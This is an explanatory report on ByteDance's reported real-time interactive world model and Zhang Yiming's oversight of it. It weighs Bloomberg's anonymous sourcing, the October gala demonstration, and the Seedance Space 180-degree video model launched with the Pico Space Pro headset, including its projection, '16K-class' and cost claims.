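# ByteDance's real-time spatial video model and Zhang Yiming's role in it

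## What did Bloomberg report, and what do its terms mean?

ByteDance is a Beijing technology company best known abroad for the video app TikTok, and in China for TikTok's sister app Douyin and for Doubao, the country's most popular AI chatbot. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded the company in 2012. Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021. Liang now holds the post, according to a profile by The Information. Seedance is ByteDance's family of video generation models, which make short clips from a user's text description, pictures or footage. Pico, which ByteDance bought in 2021, makes virtual reality (VR) headsets, goggles that fill the wearer's view with a computer-generated picture and adjust it as the head moves.

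On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg published a story headed "ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models". It described a model, then unreleased, that would generate video of a three-dimensional scene in real time and let the person inside the scene affect what happens there. Researchers call such a system a world model, a model that predicts how an environment changes, in this case in response to a user's actions. In October ByteDance showed an unreleased world model on a Douyin programme, and on 2 December it launched Seedance Space, which makes 180-degree stereoscopic video for a new Pico headset. Neither has so far been shown to be the model Bloomberg described.

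### Who told Bloomberg what

The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran Bloomberg's full text a day later as *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). A Chinese summary from the evening of Bloomberg's publication, 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动新AI模型曝光* (2026), agrees with it on every point about the model. All of Bloomberg's sources were "people familiar with the matter" who wanted to remain anonymous because the information was private. Bloomberg didn't say how many people it had spoken to or where they worked, so readers can't tell whether they worked on the project or heard about it second-hand. It did mark which claims came from several people and which from only one, but it gave no source for a few claims.

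Several people told Bloomberg that ByteDance was building the model on Seedance, and that users would make interactive virtual worlds with it for live streams, games and short-form dramas, which are serials with very short episodes made for watching on a phone. They also said that Zhang was personally overseeing the work and saw the model as a flywheel that would connect ByteDance's AI models and cloud computing with its video platforms and Pico's hardware, so that each would bring business to the others.

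These people also said the model could launch "as soon as next month", meaning October, but one of them added that the timing was uncertain and plans might change. October was therefore the earliest date, and if the model did not launch then, that alone would not show that Bloomberg's report was wrong.

A single source told Bloomberg that the model can deliver video on demand at 20 frames per second with a latency of about 0.05 seconds. Frame rate is the number of pictures shown each second, and latency is the delay between a user's action and the picture that reflects it. The story gives no other technical measurements.

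Later coverage relied heavily on two claims that Bloomberg did not separately attribute. One is that the virtual worlds would respond to the voice or movements of someone wearing a Pico headset. The other is that generation would happen in the cloud, meaning that servers in a data centre would generate the images and send them to the headset over a network. Both claims appear near the speed figures in Bloomberg's text and may well come from the same person, but the wording doesn't make this clear. Retellings have obscured this uncertainty. In *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming*, written for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) included cloud generation in the "reported specification" alongside the frame rate and latency, which presented it as more certain than Bloomberg had. Constantin also noted that The Next Web had not verified the account.

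The rest is Bloomberg's own reasoning, and it quoted nobody at ByteDance making the argument. If servers do the heavy computation, a headset needs less processing power and could cost less. Companies might then compete for users more with their models and data centres than with their hardware. Bloomberg therefore suggested that a successful model could give ByteDance a new way to compete with Meta and Apple, the two American companies that have spent most visibly on headsets.

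### ByteDance's silence and the other accounts

A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Two days later, the financial newspaper National Business Daily had no official answer either, but its reporter 李 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* that an anonymous person with knowledge of the matter called some of the market rumours untrue.

The insider did not say which rumours were false. They could be about the launch month, the speed figures, Zhang's role, or gossip that Bloomberg never printed. "Some" also suggests that other rumours were accurate. The remark is a reason not to treat the whole story as confirmed, but it does not show which part to doubt.

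财联社's *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026), dated 8 September, is safer to count as a repeat of Bloomberg's story than as independent confirmation. In it, a reporter for the business paper STAR Market Daily wrote of having "learned" that ByteDance was preparing a real-time spatial video model. But the item lists the same three uses in the same order, describes Seedance in the same terms and makes the same comparison with Genie, Google's world model. It leaves out Zhang and the speed figures and adds no new details, though a reporter with a separate source would probably have found at least one.

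Accounts of ByteDance's work before September provide better support. KrASIA's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, which draws on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, listed world models among the company's main AI goals for the year. 字母榜's *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026), a commentary from late October, described a June leak about a world model based on Seedance. In that account, the user puts on a Pico headset and says a sentence or makes a movement, and the cloud generates a world that changes to match. ByteDance aimed to release at least one version by the end of 2026 and to meet the standard set by Google's Genie 3.

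If the June leak contained all of that, it supports the two claims that Bloomberg left unattributed. But 字母榜 gave no source for the leak and was writing seven weeks after Bloomberg's story, so it could easily have mixed details from September into its account of June.

李 quoted Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, as calling video generation a very effective route to world models. Tan reasoned that a developer can train on the huge stock of existing video without collecting special data or building in many assumptions. His comments fit the claim that ByteDance would start from Seedance, but they are about the method and don't show that a product was weeks away.

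On 24 August, two weeks before Bloomberg's story, Pico moved the launch of its Space Pro headset from 2 September to the fourth quarter, saying that it had seen an exciting new opportunity and wanted time for a major software upgrade. Road to VR's *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google’s Genie* raised a possible link between the delay and ByteDance's model but left the question open, noting that a worldwide component shortage might also have been causing Pico trouble.

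Together, these accounts make it quite likely that ByteDance was working on an interactive world model derived from Seedance and meant for Pico. The speed figures are less certain because they still come from one anonymous person.

### Twenty frames a second and 0.05 seconds

"Real time" means the model has to generate each second of video within a second. It also can't generate far ahead, because what comes next depends on which way the viewer turns. With an ordinary video generator such as Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released at the end of July and which produces up to 30 seconds of footage in one go, the user can wait for the clip because nothing in it depends on what they do while watching.

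Frame rate and latency measure different things. A live television broadcast can have a good frame rate and still arrive several seconds late, but viewers don't mind because they aren't trying to steer it. In a responsive world, users feel the delay because the picture briefly keeps showing the old direction after they turn.

The two figures in Bloomberg's story, 20 frames per second and 0.05 seconds, match, because at that frame rate a new picture is due every 0.05 seconds. That may be a coincidence, or the source may have been giving the time the model needs to produce one frame. In that case the wearer would notice a longer delay, because the headset's signal has to travel to the data centre and the picture has to be compressed, sent back, unpacked and displayed. If 0.05 seconds covers the whole trip, the model must produce each frame in less time than that, since the network uses up part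 of it. Bloomberg's text supports either reading, but the second would mean a rather more responsive system.

Bloomberg did not report the model's resolution, its field of view, how long a generated world stays coherent, or what hardware produced the 20 frames. A small, blurry picture is much easier to generate at that rate than a large, sharp one, so the numbers describe little beyond how responsive the model is supposed to be.

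### Turning left and pushing a cup

Apple uses "spatial video" more narrowly than Bloomberg does, for recordings with depth that a viewer sees as if through a window. WWDC Notes' *Build compelling spatial photo and video experiences*, a summary of an Apple session for developers, distinguishes these from 3D films, which play on a flat surface, and from immersive video, which covers 180 degrees. Bloomberg applied the term to something generated on the spot that places the user within a three-dimensional scene. It is more useful here to define the term broadly, as video with depth that is made to be seen from inside a scene and is usually shown in a headset.

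Suppose a user is looking at a kitchen table with a cup on it. The user turns left, then reaches out and pushes the cup.

If the kitchen is an ordinary video clip, neither action has any effect. The clip is a fixed series of flat pictures, so the cup falls only if the clip already shows it falling. To see what lies to the left, the user has to ask for another clip. 字母榜 made the same point about a character in a video, saying that a conventional model told to turn the character left can only generate a new clip in which that happens.

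A 180-degree stereoscopic video covers everything in front of the viewer from far left to far right. It holds a separate image for each eye, which the brain combines to perceive depth, so the cup now looks solid and close enough to touch. When the user turns left, the headset shows a different part of the existing picture, but the picture ends a quarter-turn from the centre. If the user pushes at the cup, their hand meets nothing and the cup stays where it was. In a real kitchen, the user could lean over to see behind the cup, but the video can't show that view because its camera position is fixed.

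When the user turns left, an interactive world model takes the turn as an input and generates what the user should now see, so it doesn't need a finished picture of that view beforehand. When the user pushes the cup, the push is also an input. The model has to predict that the cup will slide, tip over the edge and fall, and it has to draw each stage in time. If the user looks away and back again, the cup should still be on the floor.

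梦瑶 (2026), in *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了。。。*, observed that today's generators can fairly easily keep a cup looking the same throughout a video. Once somebody lifts the cup or knocks it off the table, the model also has to track where it is and how it relates to other objects, and to predict the collision and the fall. Roboticists call the full description of such facts at a given moment the state of the world. Users see only pictures that depend on this state, and their actions change it.

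Systems called world models differ in how they handle state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, the company that AI researcher Fei-Fei Li founded, sorts them into three types. Renderers output pictures for people to look at. Simulators output the state itself, as geometry and physics that other programs can use. Planners output actions, such as a robot's next movement. The taxonomy classes Genie 3 as a renderer, even though Genie 3 responds to its user. Such a system keeps no record of the cup's coordinates, so the cup stays in its place on the floor only to the extent that the model carries it over from one picture to the next.

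Bloomberg compared the ByteDance model to Genie. If the comparison is right, the model is also a renderer, which suits games and dramas better than the robotics and autonomous systems mentioned in Bloomberg's opening sentence. World Labs argues that renderers are designed to produce plausible-looking output, and that nobody should rely on that output to train a robot. World Labs has a commercial interest in this argument because it presents its own product, Marble, as a step towards simulation. But Tan has said that some robotics companies already use Seedance to make synthetic training data.

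A product can have depth without responsiveness, or the reverse. Seedance Space provides depth by generating a separate image for each eye, according to *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (Lignel, 2026). The October demonstration showed responsiveness, which doesn't require a headset, when a presenter used a keyboard and mouse to move through a generated world. The model Bloomberg reported on would presumably need both depth and responsiveness, although Bloomberg didn't mention a separate image for each eye.

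## Was the model launched after the October target?

ByteDance did not publicly launch the reported model in October, and news coverage up to 3 December 2026 mentions no release, product name, technical report or official statement about it. The most recent account is TMTPost's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？*, a commentary published the day after ByteDance launched its new Pico headset. It covers the launch event at length but cites "media reports" for the interactive model that runs at 20 frames per second, and calls world models a long-term exploration for ByteDance, which suggests that the model was not shown at the event.

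A quieter release is harder to rule out. ByteDance could have given a few business customers access through Volcano Engine, or published a paper through Seed, its AI research and model division, without the general press noticing. But a product that the company's founder personally oversees would probably not go unnoticed for long. ByteDance also isn't late by its reported schedule. As Constantin pointed out, an October launch would have been ahead of the year-end target that 36Kr had reported.

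### From the postponed headset to Seedance Space

On 24 August, Pico moved the Space Pro's launch from 2 September to the fourth quarter. 李 reported that Pico had spotted its "exciting new opportunity" during the last round of checks. According to TMTPost, Pico said the hardware and software were close to complete. By early September, the US Federal Communications Commission had certified a new Pico headset, which 李 expected to be the Space Pro. So Pico was probably not waiting to finish the device itself, though the worldwide component shortage could still have caused trouble, because a finished design needs parts.

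Bloomberg's story followed on 7 September. It said the model could launch as early as October, in the same quarter to which Pico had just moved the headset's launch. Readers could easily conclude that Pico was holding back the headset for the model.

ByteDance's unreleased world model appeared on a television gala on 11 October. Google released Genie 4 on 28 October. The next day, 字母榜 wrote that ByteDance had still not formally published any details of its own model, and urged the company to release it soon.

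Pico launched the Space Pro on 2 December, exactly three months after the original date. 李 (2026) reported in *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* that ByteDance announced Seedance Space at the event and called it the world's first immersive video generation model. The model builds on Seedance 2.5 and came with an app, PICO Story, that makes an immersive video from one sentence, and a computer program for professional creators. 李 did not mention real-time video generation or scenes that react to the viewer.

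The launch suggests a simpler explanation for the delay, one that doesn't need the reported model. Pico had wanted time for a major software upgrade, and TMTPost treated several new features as the first results of the extra months. Doubao became a floating assistant in the headset's operating system, where it can recognise the wearer's surroundings through the cameras and carry out more than 300 shortcut commands. A developer on stage made small 3D apps by speaking and gesturing. Together with Seedance Space, these features are enough to count as the upgrade Pico wanted.

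It is still possible that Pico hoped to include the interactive model but ByteDance couldn't get it ready. Pico would then have had little reason to mention it at the launch. But nobody has reported that ByteDance missed a deadline.

### A paper plane, a spoon and a door

The October demonstration was part of 2026美好奇妙夜, roughly "Wonderful Night 2026", a variety gala in its eighth year with more than 60 performers, guests and online creators. ByteDance's Douyin Group produced the gala with Beijing Satellite TV, according to 慢放, in *2026美好奇妙夜*. Tim of MediaStorm (影视飓风), a Chinese video channel, presented the demonstration.

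梦瑶 described the item the next day. Tim entered one sentence, and the system generated a room from the viewpoint of a miniature person. He then flew through the room on a paper plane, steering with a keyboard and mouse. When he wanted a spoon, the system made one, and his character climbed along it as if it were a rock face. Finally, he drew a door with outer space on the other side.

The later steps are harder for a model than the flight. During the flight, the model has to draw the same room from a moving viewpoint. For the spoon, it has to add an object to a scene that is already running and make the object solid enough for a character to hold. For the door, it has to join two unrelated places as the user moves between them.

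Tim's item also included a famous scene from the Hong Kong film *King of Comedy*. DoNews' *奇妙撑场，美好扩容，2026美好奇妙夜藏着什么新故事？* reports that the scene once took more than ten camera positions, and that a creator could now rework it in a virtual setting by drawing a path of movement. This is a different kind of control because the user plans the movement first and can wait for the result, so the software need not run in real time. ByteDance may therefore have been showing more than one tool.

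### What viewers could judge from a broadcast

It isn't clear how much of the item happened live. DoNews reported that Tim typed his description at the gala, whereas 字母榜 wrote that he showed a video. Both could be right if he typed on stage and the production then played footage recorded earlier.

In another act that evening, the dancer Yang Liping performed her best-known piece, a peacock dance, in front of a screen on which a digital peacock moved in time with her. DoNews credited the peacock to the motion transfer feature of Seedance 2.5, which applies a performer's movements to a generated figure. Seedance 2.5 produces finished clips, and Yang has been dancing this piece for almost forty years, so ByteDance could have generated the peacock from a rehearsal and relied on her to repeat the steps. The peacock would then have seemed to respond to her, even though the clip had been made beforehand.

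A presenter could also rehearse his mouse movements to match a recording of a paper plane. There is no particular reason to think Tim did this, but viewers of a broadcast can't rule it out.

If Tim really was steering, viewers could have noticed a delay of half a second, but they couldn't have confirmed a delay as short as the 0.05 seconds in Bloomberg's story. Chinese television traditionally shows 25 pictures a second, or one every 0.04 seconds, so a delay of 0.05 seconds is barely longer than the gap between two pictures. Measuring it would require filming Tim's hand and the screen together in one uncut shot with a high-speed camera.

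Editing can also hide the wait between the typed sentence and the finished room. A system might take a minute to prepare a room and then respond immediately to every key press. ByteDance could also have given one user, for one evening, far more computing power than it could afford to give each customer.

Consistency, meaning how well a generated world keeps its objects and layout when the user looks away and returns, is difficult to judge from this kind of flight. A plane that keeps going forward mostly reaches places the viewer hasn't seen before, where any plausible picture will do. A harder test would be to fly back through the door and check whether the spoon is still where Tim left it. 梦瑶 argued that terrain and objects must keep their relative positions wherever the user goes, and took the demonstration as a sign that ByteDance's model can do this, but the flight 梦瑶 described included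 no return trip.

Producers can also try many sentences beforehand and keep those that work. At best, the demonstration shows that ByteDance had a system that could do these things at least once. It still adds to the evidence from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, because a ByteDance business had now shown interactive worlds to a national television audience.

### One project or three?

The table compares the reported model with the two things ByteDance has shown publicly. Entries for the reported model come from Bloomberg's story and remain unconfirmed.

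| | Reported model | October demonstration | Seedance Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Voice or movements of a headset wearer | A sentence, then keyboard and mouse; a drawn door | A sentence or a photograph |
| **Interactivity** | Yes: the world responds to the user | Yes, as presented: flying, making objects, climbing | None announced beyond looking around |
| **Real-time operation** | Yes: 20 frames per second, latency of about 0.05 seconds | Appeared so on stage; actual speed unknown | Unknown; none announced |
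| **Device** | Pico headset, with generation in the cloud | Computer controls; headset support and place of generation unknown | Pico Space Pro for viewing |
| **Availability** | No release reported by 3 December 2026; launch date unknown | No release reported by 3 December 2026; launch date unknown | Launched 2 December 2026 |

The reported model and the October demonstration could be the same thing, though their similarities don't prove it. Both come from ByteDance, both let the user change a generated world, and the demonstration took place in the month Bloomberg had named. A source who knew that ByteDance planned to unveil something in October might loosely have called that a launch. Constantin, drawing on 36Kr's reporting, also placed the reported model on the entertainment side of ByteDance's research rather than the side that serves robots. The demonstration's miniature world with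 a paper plane belongs on the entertainment side too.

字母榜 went further and discussed Zhang's project and Tim's demonstration as if they were one piece of work. It later gave about 20 frames per second as the current speed of "ByteDance's world model". That figure matches the one from Bloomberg's single source, and 字母榜 gave no evidence that anyone had measured it on the system Tim used.

The keyboard and mouse are only weak evidence against a match. Developers often test software on an ordinary computer before adapting it for a headset, and a model that can turn the view left when the user moves a mouse could learn to do the same when the user turns their head.

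A more serious doubt is whether Seedance produced the pictures. Bloomberg's sources said the reported model was based on Seedance, but ByteDance also has Seed3D, which turns a picture into a three-dimensional object with a definite shape and surface. 字母榜 also described a separate Seed team, set up in 2026, for world models based on 3D simulation. If that team made the demonstration, Tim's spoon might have been an actual 3D object placed in a 3D room, which could look much the same on television, and the system might have little to do with Seedance.

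Having the same purpose also doesn't prove that two efforts are the same project, because ByteDance has assigned parallel teams to one problem before. According to 字母榜, it had two groups developing models for robots in 2025, one working mainly with simulated data and the other with real-world data. It merged them in 2026.

Seedance Space matches the reported model in other ways. It builds on Seedance, makes spatial video, and arrived with a Pico headset. But it lacks the feature that made Bloomberg's story interesting, a world that responds while the user is in it. If Seedance Space could do that, ByteDance would surely have announced it at the launch of its most expensive consumer headset. The company may have cut an ambitious project down to something it could ship, but no source has reported that.

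Bloomberg's sources may also have known about two projects and described them as one, which would explain the overlaps without all three being the same. "Spatial video", "built on Seedance" and "for Pico" fit Seedance Space, while "interactive" and "real time" fit the October demonstration. A mix-up would be consistent with what the insider told 李 in September, that some of the rumours were untrue.

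However, The Star's copy of Bloomberg's story attributes both the Seedance base and the interactive worlds to several people. If these were separate projects, those people would all have had to make the same mistake, or to describe a plan that joined the two before either was ready.

The October demonstration was quite possibly an early version of the reported model, though no published evidence links it to Seedance or to a headset. Seedance Space is more likely a separate product from the same family of video models.

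## What is Seedance Space, and how was it received?

Lignel, drawing on Pico's product page, reports that ByteDance's Seed team made Seedance Space, which generates 180-degree video for headsets. The model generates a separate picture for each eye, according to 辛 (2026), in *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，构建虚实融合的智能空间体验*, and 雷峰网's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验*, which are almost identical and so evidently reprint Pico's press release.

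The two pictures have to agree very closely. The brain works out distance from how much an object's position differs between them. A cup one metre away appears in slightly different places, while a distant mountain appears in almost the same place. If a coat button is missing from one picture, or sits a little too far to one side, the viewer sees a shimmer or a button at the wrong distance.

A camera with two lenses gets most of this right because it records a real scene. Apple has shown developers a Blackmagic Design camera that records 180-degree video with two 8K sensors. The factory measures how each lens relates to its sensor, and the video file carries those measurements to the headset. Seedance Space has no lenses, so it must produce matching pictures from what it learned in training. ByteDance has not published a technical report explaining how it does this.

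Viewers can't step into a Seedance Space video, because its camera position is fixed. ByteDance still promoted it with a slogan that translates roughly as "generate it on the spot, then step right in", quoted in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026). *豆包版 Vision Pro发布，能超越苹果吗？* (2026), from the technology site 爱范儿, went further and called Seedance Space the "world model" from leaks earlier in the year. Going by what ByteDance has announced, the scenes aren't interactive, so that name is wrong.

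### Turning half a sphere into a rectangle

A 180-degree video needs a colour for every point on a half-sphere centred on the viewer's head, stretching from far left to far right and from straight up to straight down. But video frames, including those that generators like Seedance 2.5 produce, are rectangular grids of pixels. The maker therefore needs a rule, called a projection, that assigns each point on the half-sphere a place in the rectangle. For each point on its display, the headset works out the viewing direction, uses the projection to find the matching place in the rectangle, and shows the colour stored there.

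Every such rule distorts something, just as every flat map distorts the globe. The simplest one works like a school map of the world, with a column for each compass direction and a row for each angle above or below the horizon. All rows have the same number of pixels, although the circles they represent get smaller towards the top and bottom. At 60 degrees above the horizon, the circle is half as long as the horizon, so half of that row's pixels are superfluous. The single point straight overhead fills an entire row. As a result, the file uses a lot of its pixels for the ceiling and floor.

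An equi-angular projection instead maps the view onto a cube around the viewer, extending each line of sight until it hits a face. The front half of the sphere covers the whole front face and half of each of the four faces around it, and software can pack these pieces into a rectangle.

The cube gets rid of most of the waste at the top and bottom, but a plain cube has the smaller flaw of showing the least detail straight ahead, where people look most. A line of sight at an angle θ from the centre of a face hits that face at a distance from the centre proportional to tan θ, which grows faster as θ increases. The first degree next to the centre therefore gets just over half as much of the face as the last degree before the edge, from 44 to 45.

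The equi-angular version spaces the points by angle. Since the edge of the face is at 45 degrees, a point 30 degrees from the centre is 30/45, or two thirds, of the way to the edge. On the plain cube it would be only 58% of the way, because tan 30° is about 0.58. Each degree gets the same number of pixels along the horizontal and vertical lines through the middle of the face, and approximately the same number elsewhere. Google introduced this layout for YouTube's VR videos in 2017.

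Pico calls its own version FW-EAC. EAC usually stands for "equi-angular cubemap", and FW presumably stands for "forward-weighted", which is how Lignel describes the projection. Pico hasn't published the formula, but the aim must be to give each degree in front of the viewer more pixels than one at the sides.

As a hypothetical example, a picture with 45 pixels per degree across 180 degrees is 8,100 pixels wide. Keeping 45 pixels per degree in the middle 60 degrees and using 15 per degree in the other 120 reduces the width to 4,500 pixels. With the same proportional reduction in height, the whole picture needs less than a third of the pixels and looks just as sharp straight ahead.

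The sides are blurrier as a result. The maker fixes the distribution of pixels when creating the file, so Lignel's statement that FW-EAC concentrates detail where the viewer is looking is true only while the viewer looks ahead. Someone who turns 70 degrees to look out of a window sees the coarser part of the picture. This works well for a drama whose actors stay in the middle, but less well for a nature film in which viewers are meant to look around.

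### What "16K-class" can mean

Pico's product page advertises "16K-class" sharpness at the centre of the picture, and the press release says "about 16K equivalent". A 16K picture is normally 15,360 pixels wide, but Pico hasn't explained what width its figure refers to.

爱范儿 interpreted the figure as the total for both eyes, with up to 8K for each. An 8K picture is 7,680 pixels wide, or about 43 pixels per degree across 180 degrees.

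The word "equivalent" suggests a different meaning, a comparison with 360-degree video. Such a video, at 16K wide, also has about 43 pixels per degree. In that case, Seedance Space would match it straight ahead and be less sharp elsewhere, as expected from a forward-weighted projection. The headset's display makes this reading more plausible. PICO lists it at 40 pixels per degree, rising to 45 at the centre, and 45 times 360 is 16,200. "16K-class" may therefore just mean that the middle of the video is as sharp as the headset can show. If each eye had 16K across its half-sphere, the video would have 85 pixels per degree, and the display could show only slightly more than half of them in each direction.

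A viewer looking straight ahead would see the same picture under 爱范儿's reading as under the comparison with 360-degree video, but the two differ at the sides and in how much picture the model has to generate. DoNews reported that ByteDance opened the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to outside developers only on 16 November, about two weeks before the launch. A 4K picture is 3,840 pixels wide, or 21 pixels per degree when spread evenly over 180 degrees. Giving more of those pixels to the forward view could raise the centre to around 43 pixels per degree without a much larger picture. ByteDance could also enlarge the picture after generating it, but that wouldn't necessarily add detail. The 16K figure is therefore a weak guide to how sharp a face or a line of text will look.

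### Pico Story and Pico Story Studio

Pico Story, the consumer app, can make a video from one sentence. Lignel reports from the product page that it can also turn real footage into a new setting, or convert a classic film into an immersive version in which the user can appear beside the stars. Pico has not explained how it licenses the films. At the launch, Pico showed an immersive video made from an old photograph, according to TMTPost.

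The film conversion differs from the Space Pro's 3D feature, which, according to the press release, can turn any 2D video into 3D while it plays, without uploading it. That feature adds depth to the existing frame. To turn a film into a 180-degree scene, a model also has to generate what the camera didn't capture, such as the rest of the room and the ceiling.

With Pico Story Studio, the computer program for professionals, film-makers can develop ideas, generate footage, edit it and preview the result in one place.

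Several reports also mention 3D apps, small games and 3D models that users can create with one sentence. 钛媒体's *头显寒冬，PICO回春* says that Pico Story makes the apps and games. The press release instead says that 3D models and lightweight apps come from PICO CLI, a separate tool that lets developers build software by describing it to an AI. Apps can react to their users, so an interactive demonstration at the launch may have had nothing to do with Seedance Space.

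### Fifty hours of video on the first day

In its press release, Pico said it expected to have more than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of video made with Seedance Space at launch, and it promised another 60 minutes every day. 爱范儿 adds that videos made by users will join the catalogue later. Nobody has published a count of how much video buyers found on the headset.

The subjects include nature, science fiction, music and history. The most prominent titles are 180-degree versions of the short dramas 万妖图录传, 谁让这个文盲修仙的 and 风水天师. The first is an AI-made fantasy series that was already popular on phones. According to *真正把头戴设备玩明白的，可能是字节旗下的PICO…* (2026), by the technology channel 差评, Pico brought in short-drama creators who improved the artwork and changed the camera work and scripts, so converting a polished series took much more than a single click.

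The best-known productions in the launch coverage are less informative about the model. Pico is producing 三体·二向箔危机, based on the science fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*, with the company Three-Body Universe and director Lu Beike. Pico is also working with BBC Studios on an enhanced version of the nature series *Planet Earth III*. The press release lists both in addition to the generated video and describes them as a showcase for 360-degree video, whereas Seedance Space makes 180-degree video. On 16 November, Lu took part in a livestream about Seedance in television production, so the model may have some role in the Three-Body film, but Pico hasn't said so.

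Reports conflict about the planned adaptation of the British television series *Black Mirror*. 凤凰网科技 wrote that Pico would turn the series into VR, and 爱范儿 expected a "spatial version". The press release describes an interactive VR experience that is part of a games deal with the rights holder, Banijay Rights. If the release is correct, the adaptation is unlikely to be existing episodes with scenery added around them.

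爱范儿 reports that the Pico headset's built-in landscapes, which surround users while they work or relax, are all real footage rather than AI-generated, and that Pico stressed that this keeps them lifelike. Users may look at a landscape for hours, which would give them time to notice errors in generated scenery.

### One fifteenth of the cost

李, who reported from the launch, wrote that ByteDance claimed a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs one fifteenth as much as conventional shooting with computer graphics and takes one fifth of the time. Lignel noted that the presenters gave no breakdown and that there are no independent figures.

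The claim is hard to judge without a named film to compare against. The model could save a lot of money on an immersive battle with dragons, which is extremely expensive to shoot and animate, but very little on a conversation in a living room, which needs little more than actors and a suitable camera. ByteDance also gave no amounts and didn't say whether its figure includes writers, sound, editing, failed attempts and the full price of the computing. ByteDance owns the servers, so its own film-makers may pay less for computing than an outside studio would.

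A production that costs one fifteenth as much as a conventional one but takes one fifth of the time spends a third as much per day. That would fit a small team working for weeks to write, choose and correct shots, rather than a film that appears soon after somebody types a sentence.

The size of the catalogue makes a large saving believable. Its 3,000 minutes equal 150 films of 20 minutes each. Conventional crews could hardly have made that much immersive video with heavy effects in the four months between the release of Seedance 2.5 and the launch. But the number of minutes doesn't measure quality, and many of them could be simple scenery.

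Most short-drama makers already use AI to make cheap flat videos, so the relevant comparison for them is with those videos rather than with a conventional immersive shoot. A 180-degree version probably costs them more than a flat one, because it requires generating two pictures and filling a much larger scene. ByteDance gave no figure for that comparison.

### What ByteDance did not disclose

Lignel lists several other gaps. ByteDance has not given a maximum clip length, a frame rate or a price for generating video, and has not announced an API that would let outside software use the model. It also hasn't said whether the headset, the small computer attached to it or ByteDance's servers generate the video.

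The shorter the clips, the more manual work a film needs. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), users can extend a 30-second Seedance 2.5 clip over several rounds. If Seedance Space has the same 30-second limit, a 20-minute film needs at least 40 generations, and somebody has to check that the actors and the room still match after every join. Low frame rates make movement jerky, which is more unpleasant when it fills the viewer's whole field of vision.

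It is hard to tell how people will use Pico Story without knowing its price, because generated video often needs several attempts and people experiment less when each attempt costs money.

Seedance Space may later get an API. 李 reported that it had partnered with Volcano Ark, the Volcano Engine platform through which businesses use ByteDance's models. But 李 mentioned the partnership in connection with copyright and gave no details, so the report doesn't show that developers will get access soon.

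### What the first reviewers saw

Early reception was mostly positive, though much of the praise was for the headset. 差评 gave the fullest description of the generated video. Its reviewer watched 万妖图录传 spread from the front to both sides and liked being able to look at the hero or at the surroundings. The reviewer felt a little like they were sitting in the scene, and found the impact much more direct than on a phone when characters and special effects filled the view.

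The same 差评 review said only that users can generate video with Seedance Space in the Story app, and did not describe making a video. It was much more thorough about the hardware. 差评 used sensors at four points on the forehead and cheeks to compare how hard different headsets press on the face. A colleague also connected PICO CLI to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and made an app that brings up stored information about whatever the wearer looks at.

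The full headline of 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026) advertised a test of one-sentence 3D generation, but the impressions the article listed from the demonstration area covered only the device's weight, comfort, field of view, sharpness and short delays. 智东西 also declared that VR's content bottleneck had been cleared, a strong conclusion to draw from a launch event. 爱范儿 was similarly enthusiastic and thought ByteDance's AI production line could end VR's long shortage of things to watch.

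No independent tests of Pico Story's speed or faults seem to have appeared by 3 December. A useful test would start with the user's own sentence, because Pico chose the finished dramas and their creators had time to fix mistakes. The tester could then close one eye at a time to check whether the two pictures match, and turn to the side to see how much less sharp the picture is there.

Critics have mostly questioned what generated video can do for Pico, and have not faulted the pictures. TMTPost said that media and developers who tried the headset at the launch gave it considerable praise, but that it was too early to judge the effect on content. Pico had already spent heavily on film rights and subsidies without creating a strong supply of things to watch. In a second TMTPost commentary, a different writer argued that generated video helps only with watching. Office work, games and everyday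 apps still depend on developers, and an expensive headset offers them few customers.

Li Xiaokai, who runs Pico, told 智东西 that headsets have five problems, the "5 Cs": content, content, content, comfort and cost. Seedance Space could ease the first three by making immersive video cheaper to produce. But TMTPost pointed out that Pico has not said how it will share revenue with video creators. Even at one fifteenth of the usual cost, a studio still needs to recover its spending from a small audience.

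## Why is Zhang Yiming involved, and who builds the model?

Bloomberg's sources said Zhang was "personally overseeing" the reported model. According to The Star's copy of the story, he coordinates work across ByteDance's business units and directs AI resources and computing capacity to the project. Nobody said he designs the model or manages its engineers. He seems to decide who has to cooperate and how much computing the project gets, while Seed does the research.

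### A founder without a title

In May 2021 Zhang told staff in a letter that he would hand the company to Liang Rubo and spend his time on long-term strategy, culture and social responsibility (ByteDance, 2021). He wrote that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager and preferred reading and daydreaming. He also warned that as a company grows, its chief executive can become too central, spend the day listening to presentations and approving requests, and fall back on ideas the company already has.

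Later that year The Information reported that Zhang had no management title or board seat but still joined other executives' meetings and group chats, mainly to discuss economic trends and future business. His retreat had made it harder for outsiders to see who decides what. By 2024 he still held "major sway" and was spending much of his time studying AI, according to South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. Wikipedia's *Zhang Yiming*, citing Reuters, says he controls more than half of the voting rights, which would give executives good reason to listen to him.

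Zhang's reported work on the model goes beyond the role he kept in 2021. Discussing where the industry is heading is strategy, but giving computing power to one project takes it from others, and an executive normally makes that decision.

### From virtual reality to Seedance

In his letter, Zhang names virtual reality, life science and scientific computation as fields that play a growing part in people's lives. 字母榜 reads the sentence as an early announcement and argues that by "virtual reality" Zhang meant world models. The letter doesn't support that reading, because virtual reality is one item in a list, and the passage is about how long inventions take to mature and never refers to generated worlds.

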